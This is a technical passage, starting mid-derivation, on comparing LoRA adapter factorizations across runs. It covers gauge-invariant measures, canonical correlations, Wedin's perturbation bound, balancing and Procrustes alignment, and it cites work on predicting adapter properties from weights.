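⟨W1, W2⟩ = tr(W1^T W2) = tr(A1^T B1^T B2 A2) = tr((B1^T B2)(A2 A1^T)).

The last step moves A1^T from the front of the trace to the end, which does not change the trace's value. Both brackets are r-by-r matrices. For 4,096 × 4,096 products of rank 16, computing the trace this way takes about 2 million multiplications, while forming just one of the products takes about 270 million. The formula also works when the two runs have different ranks.

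With W1 = W2, the same formula gives the squared norm ||W||^2 = tr((B^T B)(A A^T)). The cosine and the distance follow:

cos(W1, W2) = ⟨W1, W2⟩ / (||W1|| ||W2||),

||W1 - W2||^2 = ||W1||^2 + ||W2||^2 - 2⟨W1, W2⟩.

For the reference pair and the rotated pair, B1^T B2 is (1/√2)[[4, -4], [1, 1]], and A2 A1^T is its transpose. The trace of their product, which equals the inner product of B1A1 and B2A2, is therefore the sum of the squared entries, 8 + 8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 17. B1A1 and B2A2 each have squared norm 17, so their cosine is 1 and their distance is 0, even though the corresponding columns of B1 and B2 had cosines of only 0.894 and 0.447.

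The distance formula loses precision when the products are almost equal, because it subtracts nearly equal numbers. In single precision, relative distances below a few parts in ten thousand are lost to rounding error. It is safer to write the difference as one factorization of rank 2r, with the columns of B1 and B2 side by side and the rows of A1 above those of -A2. A QR decomposition then reduces the difference to a 2r-by-2r matrix with the same norm. This decomposition writes a matrix as Q times a small triangular matrix T, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length one. If the adapters multiply their updates by different constants, the distance must include those constants. The cosine does not depend on them as long as they are positive.

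An adapter usually changes many matrices, so comparing two adapters also requires a way to combine the results across matrices. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained one rank-8 adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles, and each adapter changed 224 matrices. They scaled every update to length one before averaging the cosines, so their average describes a typical matrix. A single cosine over all the flattened updates would give more weight to the matrices with the largest updates, and a few of those matrices could dominate the result.

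The inner product also has a form that extends to other layers. If b_s and a_s are the vectors of component s in the first run, and b'_t and a'_t those of component t in the second, it equals

Σ_s Σ_t (b_s·b'_t)(a_s·a'_t).

The sum covers every pair of components, one from each run, so the components don't need to be matched. For a CP tensor, each term has a third inner product for the third mode. For a bilinear layer, swapping u and v within a unit doesn't change the function, so the input part of each term becomes ½[(u·u')(v·v') + (u·v')(v·u')]. The resulting distance is zero exactly when the two layers compute the same function, including when they belong to the continuous families that Kruskal's condition does not rule out.

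### Singular values

The singular values of BA depend only on the product, so they are gauge-invariant. We can compute them from the QR decompositions B = Q_B T_B and A^T = Q_A T_A. Then BA = Q_B(T_B T_A^T)Q_A^T, so the r-by-r matrix T_B T_A^T has the same non-zero singular values as BA. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 0.78 milliseconds for a full decomposition computed this way, against 73 milliseconds for decomposing the full product directly.

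Singular values show how large an update is and how evenly it spreads over its directions, but they do not determine those directions or even the update's sign. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning on LoRAs* that negating one factor leaves every singular value unchanged but can destroy the fine-tuned model's performance.

### Column spaces and canonical correlations

The columns of B span the subspace of outputs that the layer can produce. A convenient description of this subspace is its projector,

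P_B = B(B^T B)^-1 B^T,

which maps any vector to the closest point in the subspace. If we replace B by BR, then

P_BR = BR(R^T B^T B R)^-1 R^T B^T = BR R^-1 (B^T B)^-1 R^-T R^T B^T = P_B.

The projector is therefore the same for every invertible R. The same argument applies to the row space of A, with the projector P_A = A^T(AA^T)^-1 A.

In *LoRA-Muon*, Cesista, Simal and colleagues (2026) use this invariance to build an optimizer. LoRA-Muon projects the gradient of the full product onto the current row space and applies Muon's rule to the result, does the same for the column space, and adds the two updates. The gradient and the projectors don't depend on the choice of factors, so neither does the ideal update to the product. This holds for all of GL(r), whereas plain gradient descent on the factors is invariant only under rotations. In small character-level language models, the loss at each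 learning rate hardly changed when Cesista and colleagues rescaled the factors by large amounts.

To compare two column spaces, we can use canonical correlations:

1. Compute the QR decompositions B1 = Q1T1 and B2 = Q2T2.
2. Form the r-by-r matrix Q1^T Q2.
3. Take its singular values c1 ≥ c2 ≥ ... ≥ cr, which all lie between 0 and 1. These are the canonical correlations, and c_i = cos θ_i gives the principal angles θ_i.

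The first canonical correlation is the largest cosine between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Unit vectors in the two subspaces have the form Q1a and Q2b, where a and b have length one, so their cosine is a^T Q1^T Q2 b, and its maximum is the largest singular value of Q1^T Q2. The second canonical correlation is the largest cosine among vectors perpendicular to the pair that attains the first, and so on. A gauge transformation can change Q1 only to Q1O for some orthogonal O, which leaves the singular values of Q1^T Q2 unchanged.

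The cosine of a very small angle is too close to 1 to be useful. An angle of 0.0001 radians has a cosine of 0.999999995, which single precision rounds to 1. The singular values of Q2 - Q1(Q1^T Q2) are the sines of the same angles and do not have this problem.

Papers often reduce the r correlations to one number, but the formula varies. Ban and Ji report the mean squared cosine, ||Q1^T Q2||_F^2 / r, while Pulici and colleagues report its square root. A value of 0.155 on the second scale is only 0.024 on the first, so overlaps from different papers are comparable only after conversion to the same scale. The squared distance between the projectors is linear in the mean squared cosine, since ||P1 - P2||_F^2 = 2r - 2||Q1^T Q2||_F^2.

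Comparing an adapter with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the whole matrix, requires a subspace of the same dimension from each update. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) uses the k strongest singular vectors of each update as the target subspace. These vectors must come from the product, because the k longest columns of B would depend on the choice of factors. The k-dimensional subspace is also unreliable if the kth and (k+1)th singular values are nearly equal, because a small change in the weights can then swap their directions.

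### How this differs from comparing activations

Canonical correlation is better known in neural network research as a way to compare activations. SVCCA, which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, runs the same inputs through two networks and records the values of a layer's units on each input. It discards low-variance directions with an SVD, then finds weighted sums of units in one network that correlate with weighted sums in the other. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues proposed a version that gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations. Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that a measure unaffected by all invertible changes of the units cannot distinguish typical layers with at least as many units as there are inputs. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is unaffected by rotations and overall scaling but not by other invertible changes.

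Activation methods compare vectors with one entry per input example, whereas the weight-space version uses no data and compares vectors with one entry per outer coordinate. If we reorder the output units of one network, the canonical correlations between activations stay the same but those between column spaces change. Activation methods therefore suit networks trained from scratch, while the weight-space version requires the networks to share outer coordinates.

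*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses both approaches. It trains sparse autoencoders, networks that express activations as combinations of a few learned features, and compares the adapters' features with the base model's. The principal angles between the two sets of feature directions averaged about 74 degrees, and CKA on the activations also indicated that the two sets were separate. The paper argues that principal angles avoid the variation between training runs of the autoencoders. This seems doubtful, since the angles are computed from the autoencoders' weights.

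### Weighting directions by the inputs

The ordinary product distance treats every input direction as equally important, but real inputs to a layer are usually much larger along some directions than along others. Let C be the average of xx^T over a set of inputs, which is their covariance matrix if their mean is zero. The average squared difference between the two layers' outputs is then

tr((W1 - W2) C (W1 - W2)^T).

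To compute it from the factors, we replace A2A1^T with A2CA1^T in the inner product and insert C the same way in the norms. We don't need to form C, because A2CA1^T is the average of (A2x)(A1x)^T over the inputs x, which we can collect while running the inputs through both factors.

The weighting can change the conclusion. The reference and the weak change have an unweighted cosine of 16/17, or 0.94. If the inputs have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviation 10 along e2 and 1 along the other axes, then C is diagonal with entries 1, 100 and 1, and the weighted cosine falls to 16/116, or 0.14. If the standard deviation along e2 is 0.1 instead, the weighted cosine rises to 0.9994.

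Canonical correlations also have a weighted version. For the row spaces, they are the singular values of

(A1CA1^T)^(-1/2) (A1CA2^T) (A2CA2^T)^(-1/2).

If the inputs have mean zero, these are the canonical correlations between the rank-space activations A1x and A2x. With C = I, the formula gives the ordinary canonical correlations between the row spaces, so comparing row spaces without data is the same as comparing rank-space activations on inputs that vary equally in every direction.

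Weighting is appropriate for testing whether two layers behave alike on a known kind of input. It could help explain results such as those of the brain-encoding adapters, whose predictions agreed closely although their updates had a cosine near zero. The unweighted distance is better for testing exact equality, or when the layer may later receive different inputs. If the inputs never vary along some direction, C is zero there, and the weighted distance can be zero even when the products differ. Both runs should use the same C, because adapters in earlier layers can change the inputs to later ones. Computing C from the frozen base model's activations is a simple choice.

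### What each measure misses

The table compares the other four example pairs with the reference pair.

| Pair | Product distance | Product cosine | Singular values | Column-space correlations | Row-space correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0 | 1 | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Rescaled | 0 | 1 | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Weak change | 1.41 | 0.94 | 4, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Re-paired | 5.83 | 0 | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

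The rotated and rescaled pairs match the reference on every measure. The product cosine is high for the weak change because the stronger component accounts for 16/17 of the squared norm. If two updates have the same singular values but share only their strongest component, and the rest are perpendicular, their cosine is 1 divided by the stable rank. Adapters with a stable rank near 1, like those of Li and colleagues, can therefore have a cosine near 1 even if they differ in every other direction. The cosine is also 1 between an update and any positive multiple of it, so the distance is worth reporting too.

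Column-space correlations show the weak change clearly because weak and strong directions count equally. But the correlations can also be low because of directions that contribute almost nothing to the product and differ between runs only by noise.

Subspace comparisons also cannot detect the re-paired case, where both subspaces match but the layer connects the inputs to the wrong outputs. Ban and Ji write that adapters are functionally aligned if their subspaces align, but this case is a counterexample. With both subspaces fixed, the product has the form Q_B M Q_A^T, where M can be any invertible r-by-r matrix. At rank 16, two adapters with identical column and row spaces can therefore differ in all 256 entries of M. If the factors have full rank and either subspace differs, however, the products must differ too.

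In the adapters of Pulici and colleagues, the column-space overlap averaged 0.155, about three times what random subspaces would give, but the product cosine averaged only 0.0066. Each term in the cosine multiplies an agreement between outputs by an agreement between inputs, so the result is small if either is small. As in the brain-encoding adapters, the random starting values of A can keep the input agreement low. Pulici and colleagues estimate that two adapters trained on identical gradients from independent starting values of A would have an average cosine of only about 0.0018. Two seeds could therefore have learned from the same signal even if their product cosine is near zero.

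Two layers can have the same singular values and the same two subspaces and still differ, as in the re-paired case. Only the product determines whether they are equal. Any two full-rank pairs with the same product are related by some R, so every gauge-invariant quantity has the same value for both and must be a function of the product. Other invariants can make a particular difference easier to see, but they add no information to the product.

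### Predicting an adapter's properties from its weights

Gauge-invariant quantities can also serve as inputs to another model that predicts what an adapter does. Putterman and colleagues trained thousands of adapters to test this. They fine-tuned 3,900 image generators on photos of individual celebrities, 2,046 on subsets of ten image classes, and 2,000 language models on subsets of ARC, a set of science questions. They then trained small neural networks to predict properties of each adapter from five kinds of input:

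- The raw factors.
- The factors after a rotation towards a fixed template, which removes the freedom in O(r) but not in GL(r).
- The singular values of the products.
- The full products.
- Compressed products. This method, GL-net, multiplies the outer sides of B and A by learned matrices that reduce them to about 32 coordinates, then forms the small product.

The table gives results on adapters that were not used to train the predictors. The CLIP score is an automatic rating of how well images match their prompts. R^2 is the share of the variation that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect.

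| Prediction task | Raw factors | Rotated factors | Singular values | Full products | GL-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, squared error (lower is better) | 0.988 | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.169 | 0.111 |
| Attributes of the celebrity, accuracy | 72.4% | 87.2% | 77.3% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| Image classes in the training data, accuracy | 49.6% | 87.8% | 65.6% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| Number of image classes, accuracy | 20.9% | 35.2% | 73.1% | 31.6% | 46.8% |
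| ARC sources in the training data, accuracy | 51.6% | 55.0% | 55.1% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| Accuracy on harder ARC questions, R^2 | 0.107 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.987 |

The predictor that used raw factors did worst on every task, and on the CLIP score it was no better than chance. Singular values were the best input for predicting how many classes the training data contained, but poor for predicting which ones, presumably because that depends on the directions of the update, which singular values omit. Singular values also predicted the language models' accuracy almost perfectly. The training settings varied at random between these adapters, so the predictor may have relied partly on the size of the update as a sign of how strong the training was.

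A later version of the work, *GL Equivariant Metanetworks for Learning on Low Rank Weight Spaces* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2025), uses more than ten thousand adapters. It reports that predictors trained on adapters of one base model also work on adapters of other models in the same family, and that they estimate CLIP scores or ARC accuracy over 50,000 times faster than standard evaluation.

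Han and colleagues instead split each product into its singular components and give the components' strengths and directions to a transformer. On language model adapters, their method W2T predicted accuracy on easier ARC questions with an average error of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.43 for GL-net and 1.29 for a simple network on raw factors. When they applied random GL(r) transformations to the factors, W2T's predictions stayed almost the same, while a version without the decomposition became unreliable. Some predictors can still use raw factors, since a vision transformer that took them as input reached a correlation of 0.92 with the true accuracy, compared with 0.99 for W2T.

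Gauge invariance does not guarantee good predictions either. When the task was to identify which emotions an adapter's training texts expressed, GL-net scored below the simple network on raw factors. W2T's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts every emotion equally, was only 5.7. Han and colleagues also used the trained predictors, without further training, to find adapters for a given task in a mixed collection. On a ranking score where 100 is perfect, W2T averaged 65.7, GL-net 44.0 and the cosine between raw weights 35.7. But on mathematics problems, the cosine scored 33.4 and W2T 25.0.

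Finding an adapter that contains the content of a particular document may be harder than finding one for a task. When Pulici and colleagues trained adapters on one article's text with questions about another, the distances between the adapters' products reflected the text rather than the questions. For each of 30 documents, they then used the product distance to choose the nearest of 120 adapters trained on other documents. In 26 cases the chosen adapter came from the same field, such as law or medicine. But when the model had to fill in facts without seeing the document, its recall was only 0.020 higher with the chosen adapter than with a random one, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.038 to 0.075. The test was too small to rule out a useful benefit, since even the document's own adapter improved recall by only 0.091 over a random one.

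## Putting factors in standard form and rotating them together

Gauge-invariant measures show how much two products differ, but not how the columns of B or the rows of A have changed. To plot the factors of two runs together, or to follow one column from run to run, we need both runs in the same rank-space coordinates. For a matrix pair, we first balance the factors, which removes the gauge freedom to stretch them and leaves only rotations and reflections. Orthogonal Procrustes then finds the rotation or reflection that brings one run's factors closest to the other's. Both steps assume that the runs share their outer coordinates.

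### Balancing the factors

The balancing step extends the QR method for computing singular values:

1. Compute the QR decompositions B = Q_B T_B and A^T = Q_A T_A.
2. Form the r-by-r core T_B T_A^T and compute its SVD, which gives two small orthogonal matrices and the diagonal matrix S of singular values.
3. Multiply Q_B by the left orthogonal matrix to get U, and Q_A by the right one to get V. Now BA = U S V^T.
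4. Set the new factors to B = U S^(1/2) and A = S^(1/2) V^T.

The product is unchanged, and B^T B = S = A A^T, so the factors are balanced. Column s of B and row s of A both have length √σ_s, where σ_s is the sth singular value. For the rescaled pair, T_B is diagonal with entries 20 and 1, T_A has entries 0.2 and 1, and the core has entries 4 and 1. The new columns of B are 2e1 and e2, as in the reference pair. Putting the rotated pair in standard form also gives the reference pair, up to signs.

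W2T, the method of Han and colleagues, gives its transformer factors in this standard form. The computation required grows with (d + k)r^2 + r^3 instead of dkr. In single precision, the results differed from a decomposition of the full product by a median of about 3 × 10^-6 for the singular values and 1.4 × 10^-5 for the product. When Han and colleagues gave the same transformer raw factors, it predicted celebrity attributes almost as poorly as ordinary networks given raw factors. A predictor using the standard form also transferred between two closely related base models. Trained on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reached a macro-F1 of 48.1 on adapters for version 1.5, compared with 50.2 for a predictor trained on version 1.5 directly.

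The standard form also works when the rank r is set too high. If the product has rank s < r, the last r - s singular values are zero, so the last r - s columns of B and rows of A are zero, and no arbitrary rows remain. If two runs have different ranks, we can add zero columns to the smaller B and zero rows to the smaller A so that the shapes match.

Balance can help training as well. Castin, Nadjahi and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced LoRA*, put the factors into this standard form after every optimizer step. Their theory concerns the condition number of the loss, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero curvature. Gradient descent converges more slowly near a minimum when this number is large. For factors that exactly fit a target matrix of rank r under squared error, it equals

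(σ_1(B)^2 + σ_1(A)^2) / min(σ_r(B)^2, σ_r(A)^2),

where σ_1 and σ_r are the largest and smallest singular values of each factor. Every balanced pair attains the lowest possible value, twice the ratio of the target's largest to its smallest singular value. This is 8 for the reference and rotated pairs. For the rescaled pair, which has the same product, it is 10,025.

The gains were modest. Castin and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen-2.5-3B at rank 8 on five instruction and coding datasets, where the final loss was at most 0.002 below that of standard LoRA. On a mathematics dataset, it was 0.009 lower at rank 8 and 0.016 lower at rank 128. They also tested RefLoRA, which keeps the factors balanced but arrives at a different balanced pair. On the mathematics dataset, RefLoRA beat standard LoRA at rank 8 but not at rank 128. All balanced pairs with the same product are equally well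 conditioned, so conditioning cannot explain the gap between the two balanced methods. Adam's dependence on the rank-space coordinates might explain it, but RefLoRA also starts with 100 steps of standard LoRA, which could also contribute.

RefLoRA's balancing rule is also useful for comparisons. It multiplies B by P^(1/2) and A by P^(-1/2), where P is the positive definite matrix that satisfies P(B^T B)P = A A^T. This balances the factors without choosing a rotation, since P = I for any pair that is already balanced, and the rule leaves that pair unchanged whatever its rotation. The Procrustes step finds the rotation anyway, so either this rule or the SVD standard form is sufficient before it. Unlike the SVD standard form, though, RefLoRA's rule requires factors of full rank.

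### Moving all the scale into one factor

Balance is not the only way to reduce GL(r) to O(r). We can instead require the rows of A to be perpendicular and of length one, so that AA^T = I. Suppose A1 and A2 both satisfy this and A2 = R^-1 A1 for some invertible R. Then

I = A2 A2^T = R^-1 A1 A1^T R^-T = R^-1 R^-T.

Multiplying by R on the left and by R^T on the right gives RR^T = I, so R is orthogonal. Singh and colleagues state this as a lemma and enforce the condition during training. For a finished adapter, we can replace A by Q_A^T if we also replace B by B T_A^T, which keeps the product, and therefore what the adapter computes, the same.

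Under this convention, every row of A has length one, even if its component contributes almost nothing to the product, so noise in a weak row counts as much as a real change in a strong one. Balanced factors avoid this because their rows and columns are shorter when the singular value is smaller.

### Signs and ties in the standard form

If all singular values are different and non-zero, the SVD standard form is unique up to signs. Multiplying a column of B and the matching row of A by -1 leaves their component unchanged, so a rank-16 factorization has 2^16, or 65,536, equivalent forms. A common rule is to make the entry with the largest absolute value in each column of B positive, but if a column's two largest entries are 0.50 and -0.49, a small change between runs can reverse their order and flip the whole column. When comparing only two runs, it is safer to choose each sign so that b·b'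 + a·a' is positive, where b and a are the column and row in one run and b' and a' are their counterparts in the other.

When two singular values coincide, any rotation of their two components is also allowed. The product e1e1^T + e2e2^T has singular values 1 and 1, and

(e1 + e2)(e1 + e2)^T/2 + (e1 - e2)(e1 - e2)^T/2

is an equally valid SVD of it. If m singular values coincide, the remaining freedom is O(m). An SVD routine will return one of these forms, but which one depends on rounding errors and on the software.

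Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near-ties cause much the same problem, and a fixed rule for ordering and signs does not solve it. Han and colleagues prove that, apart from ties, equal products get the same form under fixed conventions, but their proof does not cover products that are merely close.

### Why near-equal singular values are unreliable

Wedin's theorem, published in 1972, limits how far singular vectors can turn when a matrix changes. Let W2 = W1 + E, and let ||E|| be the spectral norm of E, its largest singular value. For the strongest singular vectors, the bound is

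sin θ ≤ ||E|| / (σ_1(W1) - σ_2(W2)),

where θ is the larger of the angles between the two left vectors and between the two right vectors, and the denominator must be positive. The turn is therefore at most the size of the noise divided by the gap between singular values.

The proof is short. Let u and v be the strongest left and right singular vectors of W1, so that W1v = σ_1 u. Write W1v as W2v - Ev, and look only at the part that lies outside the strongest left singular vector of W2. On the left-hand side, this part has length σ_1 sin θ_u, where θ_u is the angle between the two left vectors. On the right-hand side, W2v contributes at most σ_2(W2) sin θ_v, because the part of v outside the strongest right vector of W2 has length sin θ_v and W2 stretches it by at most σ_2(W2). The noise adds at most ||E||. Hence

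σ_1(W1) sin θ_u ≤ σ_2(W2) sin θ_v + ||E||.

Transposing the matrices gives the same inequality with θ_u and θ_v exchanged. The bound follows from whichever of the two inequalities has the larger angle on the left. The same argument works for the subspace of the k strongest vectors, with σ_k and σ_(k+1) replacing σ_1 and σ_2.

A small case shows how badly a near-tie can mislead. In the outer coordinates e1 and e2, let

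W1 = [[1.01, 0], [0, 0.99]] and W2 = [[1, 0.01], [0.01, 1]].

The products differ by 1.4% in relative Frobenius distance, and their cosine is 0.9999. Both have singular values 1.01 and 0.99. But the singular vectors of W1 are e1 and e2, while those of W2 are (e1 + e2)/√2 and (e1 - e2)/√2, so every column in one standard form is at 45 degrees to its counterpart in the other. The spectral norm of the difference is 0.0141, and the gap between the singular values is 0.02. Their ratio is exactly sin 45°, about 0.707, so the vectors turn as far as Wedin's theorem allows. If the singular values were 4 and 1, as in the reference pair, a difference of the same size could turn the strongest singular vectors by no more than about 0.3 degrees.

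*Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies this form of the theorem to a weight matrix before and after one training step. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a version that needs only the singular values of W1. If ||E|| is below about 0.29 times the gap σ_k - σ_(k+1), the distance between the subspaces after the best rotation is at most 2||E|| divided by that gap. In the example, ||E|| is 0.7 times the gap, so this bound does not apply.

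A column can be compared across two standard forms if ||W1 - W2|| is much smaller than the gap between the column's singular value and the nearest other singular value. Otherwise, a difference between the two versions of the column may come only from the near-tie. The nearest value can be above or below, since the column can mix with either neighbour. For the smallest nonzero singular value, the zero singular values of the full matrix also count as neighbours. In an adapter with a stable rank near 1, the strongest column usually passes this test, but the remaining columns may not.

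Wedin's bound covers the worst possible difference. For random noise, *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) derives tighter bounds and notes that Wedin's becomes loose or even useless when the gap is not large compared with the noise. But the difference between two adapters is not random noise of this kind, because it comes from training and has rank at most 2r. A large ratio therefore means only that the columns could have turned.

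### Finding the best rotation

Procrustes alignment avoids the problem of near-ties because it does not look for singular vectors in each run separately. It takes two balanced pairs and looks for one orthogonal R that minimizes

||B1 - B2 R||^2 + ||A1 - R^T A2||^2.

Rotating both of the second run's factors by the same orthogonal matrix R is a gauge transformation because R^-1 = R^T, so it doesn't change their product. In the 1960s, Peter Schönemann solved the problem of finding the best R when each run has a single matrix. Tu, Boczar and colleagues (2015), in *Low-rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Procrustes Flow*, reduce the two-factor problem to his by stacking B on top of A^T in one matrix Z for each run. The squared distances for the two factors then add up to ||Z1 - Z2 R||^2.

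The solution follows from expanding the squares:

1. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix does not change the length of B2 or A2, so the four squared norms are constant. Only the cross terms, -2 tr(B1^T B2 R) and -2 tr(A1 A2^T R), depend on R.
2. Define M = B2^T B1 + A2 A1^T, an r-by-r matrix. The sum of the cross terms is -2 tr(M^T R), so the best R maximizes tr(M^T R).
3. Compute the SVD M = U S V^T, where U, S and V now belong to M. Then tr(M^T R) = tr(V S U^T R) = tr(S U^T R V).
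4. The matrix U^T R V is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace is therefore at most the sum of the singular values of M. It reaches this maximum when U^T R V = I, which gives R = U V^T.

The remaining squared distance, or residual, is

||B1||^2 + ||A1||^2 + ||B2||^2 + ||A2||^2 - 2(s_1 + ... + s_r),

where s_1 to s_r are the singular values of M. As with the product distance, it is more accurate for nearly equal runs to compute the differences between the aligned factors directly. *Proximal algorithms for constrained composite optimization, with applications to solving low-rank SDPs* (2019) derives the solution from a trace inequality and notes a property that can serve as a check on the code. After alignment, B2^T B1 + A2 A1^T must be symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues.

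In the near-tie example, the squared distance between the two standard forms is 2.34, even with the best choice of signs. After Procrustes alignment it is 0.0002, out of a total squared norm of 8. The alignment removes the 45-degree rotation and leaves only the difference between the products.

Any two balanced versions of the same full-rank pair differ by an orthogonal matrix, and the minimization covers all orthogonal matrices. The residual therefore depends only on the two products, so it is itself gauge-invariant once the factors are balanced. It also stays small whenever the products are close. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) proves a bound for a single matrix without any assumption about gaps. Applied to the stacked balanced factors, together with a standard inequality for the difference of two matrix square roots, it gives

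residual ≤ 2√(2r) ||W1 - W2||.

A bound in the other direction follows from writing the difference between the products as (B1 - B2 R)A1 + B2 R(A1 - R^T A2). If D is the square root of the residual, then

||W1 - W2|| ≤ D √(σ_1(W1) + σ_1(W2)).

Both norms are Frobenius norms. The residual is zero exactly when the products are equal, so an analyst who only wants to test equality can use the product distance and skip the alignment.

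The Procrustes residual gives weak directions more weight than the product distance does, but less than the subspace measures do. Suppose two products have singular values 4 and 0.04, share their strong component exactly, and have perpendicular weak components. The weak components account for 0.01% of the squared norm of the products, so the product cosine is almost 1. They account for 1% of the squared norm of the balanced factors, so the Procrustes residual is 1% of its maximum. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0.

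### Reflections, weights and unrestricted fits

R should be free to include reflections, because a reflection in rank space is as much a gauge transformation as a rotation is. Studies of three-dimensional shapes often forbid reflections because a left hand is not a rotated right hand, but that reason does not apply here. For example, flipping the signs of e2 in both factors of the reference pair leaves the product unchanged and makes M diagonal with entries 8 and -2. With reflections allowed, the residual is 0. With only rotations, the best trace is 6 instead of 10, and a residual of 8 remains even though the two layers are identical. Some Procrustes routines return only rotations by default, so it is worth checking whether a routine allows reflections.

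Changing the overall scale of both factors is not a gauge transformation, although the study of shapes usually permits it. Doubling both B and A, for example, quadruples the adapter's update. Each adapter multiplies its update by a constant, which should be absorbed into the factors before balancing. No further rescaling is legitimate after that.

The two terms can also be given different weights, w_B and w_A, which changes the solution only by making M = w_B B2^T B1 + w_A A2 A1^T. Equal weights are the natural choice for balanced factors, since B and A then have equal norms. If the factors are unbalanced, the larger one dominates the fit even with equal weights. Putterman and colleagues rotated their adapters by the joint solution with equal weights but did not balance them first. Tu and colleagues solve a related recovery problem by training. They start from balanced factors and add a penalty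 on ||B^T B - AA^T||^2 to keep them balanced.

To weight directions by the inputs, we can replace A with AC^(1/2) in both runs before balancing, where C is the matrix from the weighted product distance. RefLoRA's rule is convenient here because it needs only the small matrices B^T B and ACA^T. The Procrustes step then uses M = B2^T B1 + A2CA1^T.

One might also skip the balancing and fit an arbitrary invertible R. This works if the products are exactly equal, but if they are only close, the fit can go badly wrong. Suppose both runs have A with rows 2e1 and 0.1e2, and B2 has the same vectors as its columns. In B1, the first column has changed slightly to 2e1 + 0.1e2. The products differ by 5%. An unrestricted R can match B perfectly by adding the weak column of B2 to its strong one:

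R = [[1, 0], [1, 1]].

But R^-1 then subtracts the strong row of A2 from the weak one, so the weak row becomes -2e1 + 0.1e2 instead of 0.1e2. Matching B perfectly causes an error of length 2 in A, while R = I leaves a total residual of only 0.01. This happens because solving for R divides by the small singular values of B2, and the inverse carries the resulting error into the strong part of A.

Fitting both factors together with R and R^-1 limits this damage but has no simple closed-form solution like the one for orthogonal R. *GNMR* (2021) points out that the Procrustes distance is symmetric and always has a minimizer, unlike the distance with an unrestricted matrix. One-by-one matrices show the asymmetry of the unrestricted distance. Suppose one run has B = 1 and A = 1, and the other has B = 20 and A = 0.2, so the products are 1 and 4. If we rescale the second run to fit the first, the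 smallest squared distance is 2, at B = 2 and A = 2. If we rescale the first to fit the second, it is about 0.02, at B = 20 and A = 0.05. The distance depends on which run stays fixed and how unbalanced that run is.

### The example pairs

The table gives squared residuals against the reference pair. In each case the squared norms of the balanced factors add up to 20, which is the largest possible squared residual. The last two columns show the residuals when we choose R to fit only one factor.

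| Pair | Both factors, unbalanced | Both factors, balanced | B only, balanced | A only, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled | 327.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Re-paired | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

For the rotated pair, M has singular values 8 and 2, so the residual is 20 - 2 × 10 = 0. R is the 45-degree rotation that undoes the original rotation, and applying it makes the factors agree column by column.

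The rescaled pair shows why balancing has to come first. Without it, M is diagonal with entries 40.4 and 2, and the best orthogonal matrix is the identity. No rotation can shorten the column 20e1 to 2e1, so a residual of 18^2 + 1.8^2 = 327.24 remains between two identical layers. After balancing, the residual is 0. An analyst who skipped balancing because they assumed Procrustes removes all the freedom in the factors would mistake the residual of 327.24 for a very large difference between the runs.

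In the re-paired case, B is identical to the reference B, so aligning B alone gives a perfect match even though the adapters differ. Aligning A alone misses the weak change, because only B differs there. Fitting a separate rotation to each factor also understates the difference, because using one rotation for B and another for A changes the product. For the re-paired case, the two separate residuals add up to 2, much less than the joint residual of 10. A published alignment of B alone, such as the one Singh and colleagues use, is therefore evidence about an adapter's outputs, not about the adapter as a whole.

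The re-paired case also shows that R may be poorly determined even when the residual is clear. M = [[4, 2], [2, 1]] has singular values 5 and 0, and both the identity and the reflection [[0.6, 0.8], [0.8, -0.6]] are optimal choices of R. Both give a total residual of 10. The identity puts all of it in A, while the reflection puts 6.4 in B and 3.6 in A, so the first solution does not show that only A changed. It helps to check the singular values of M before interpreting individual columns, because directions with values near zero can rotate freely with little effect on the fit.

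### More than two runs

Distances between runs should come from aligning each pair directly, which needs only an r-by-r SVD per pair. Aligning every run to one reference run is the simplest method, but the distances between the other runs then depend on which run is the reference. For example, if we align the weak change and the re-paired case to the reference pair, the squared distance between them is 12 with one of the two equally good solutions for the re-paired case and 8.8 with the other. Aligning the two directly gives 8.69. A common reference is appropriate when all the factors must be in one coordinate system, such as for plotting.

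Generalized Procrustes analysis reduces the dependence on the reference:

1. Balance the factors of every run.
2. Align all runs to one of them.
3. Average the aligned factors.
4. Align every run to this average, compute the new average, and repeat until the total squared distance to the average stops falling.

Neither step can increase the total squared distance to the average, because the alignment finds the best rotations for the current average, and the mean then minimizes the total for those rotations. For n runs, this total equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of aligned runs, divided by n, so the criterion treats all runs equally. The procedure can still stop at a local minimum, so repeating it from a few different starting runs is worthwhile. The average is also a pair of factors, but their product is generally not the average of the runs' products, so the average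 serves only as a coordinate system here.

The starting reference should represent the other runs well. Putterman and colleagues chose a random adapter as their template, which is adequate for thousands of adapters that only need a shared orientation. With only ten runs, a random choice could land on a failed run, which would be a poor reference. It is better to use the run with the smallest total residual when aligned to the others. Finding it takes 45 small SVDs.

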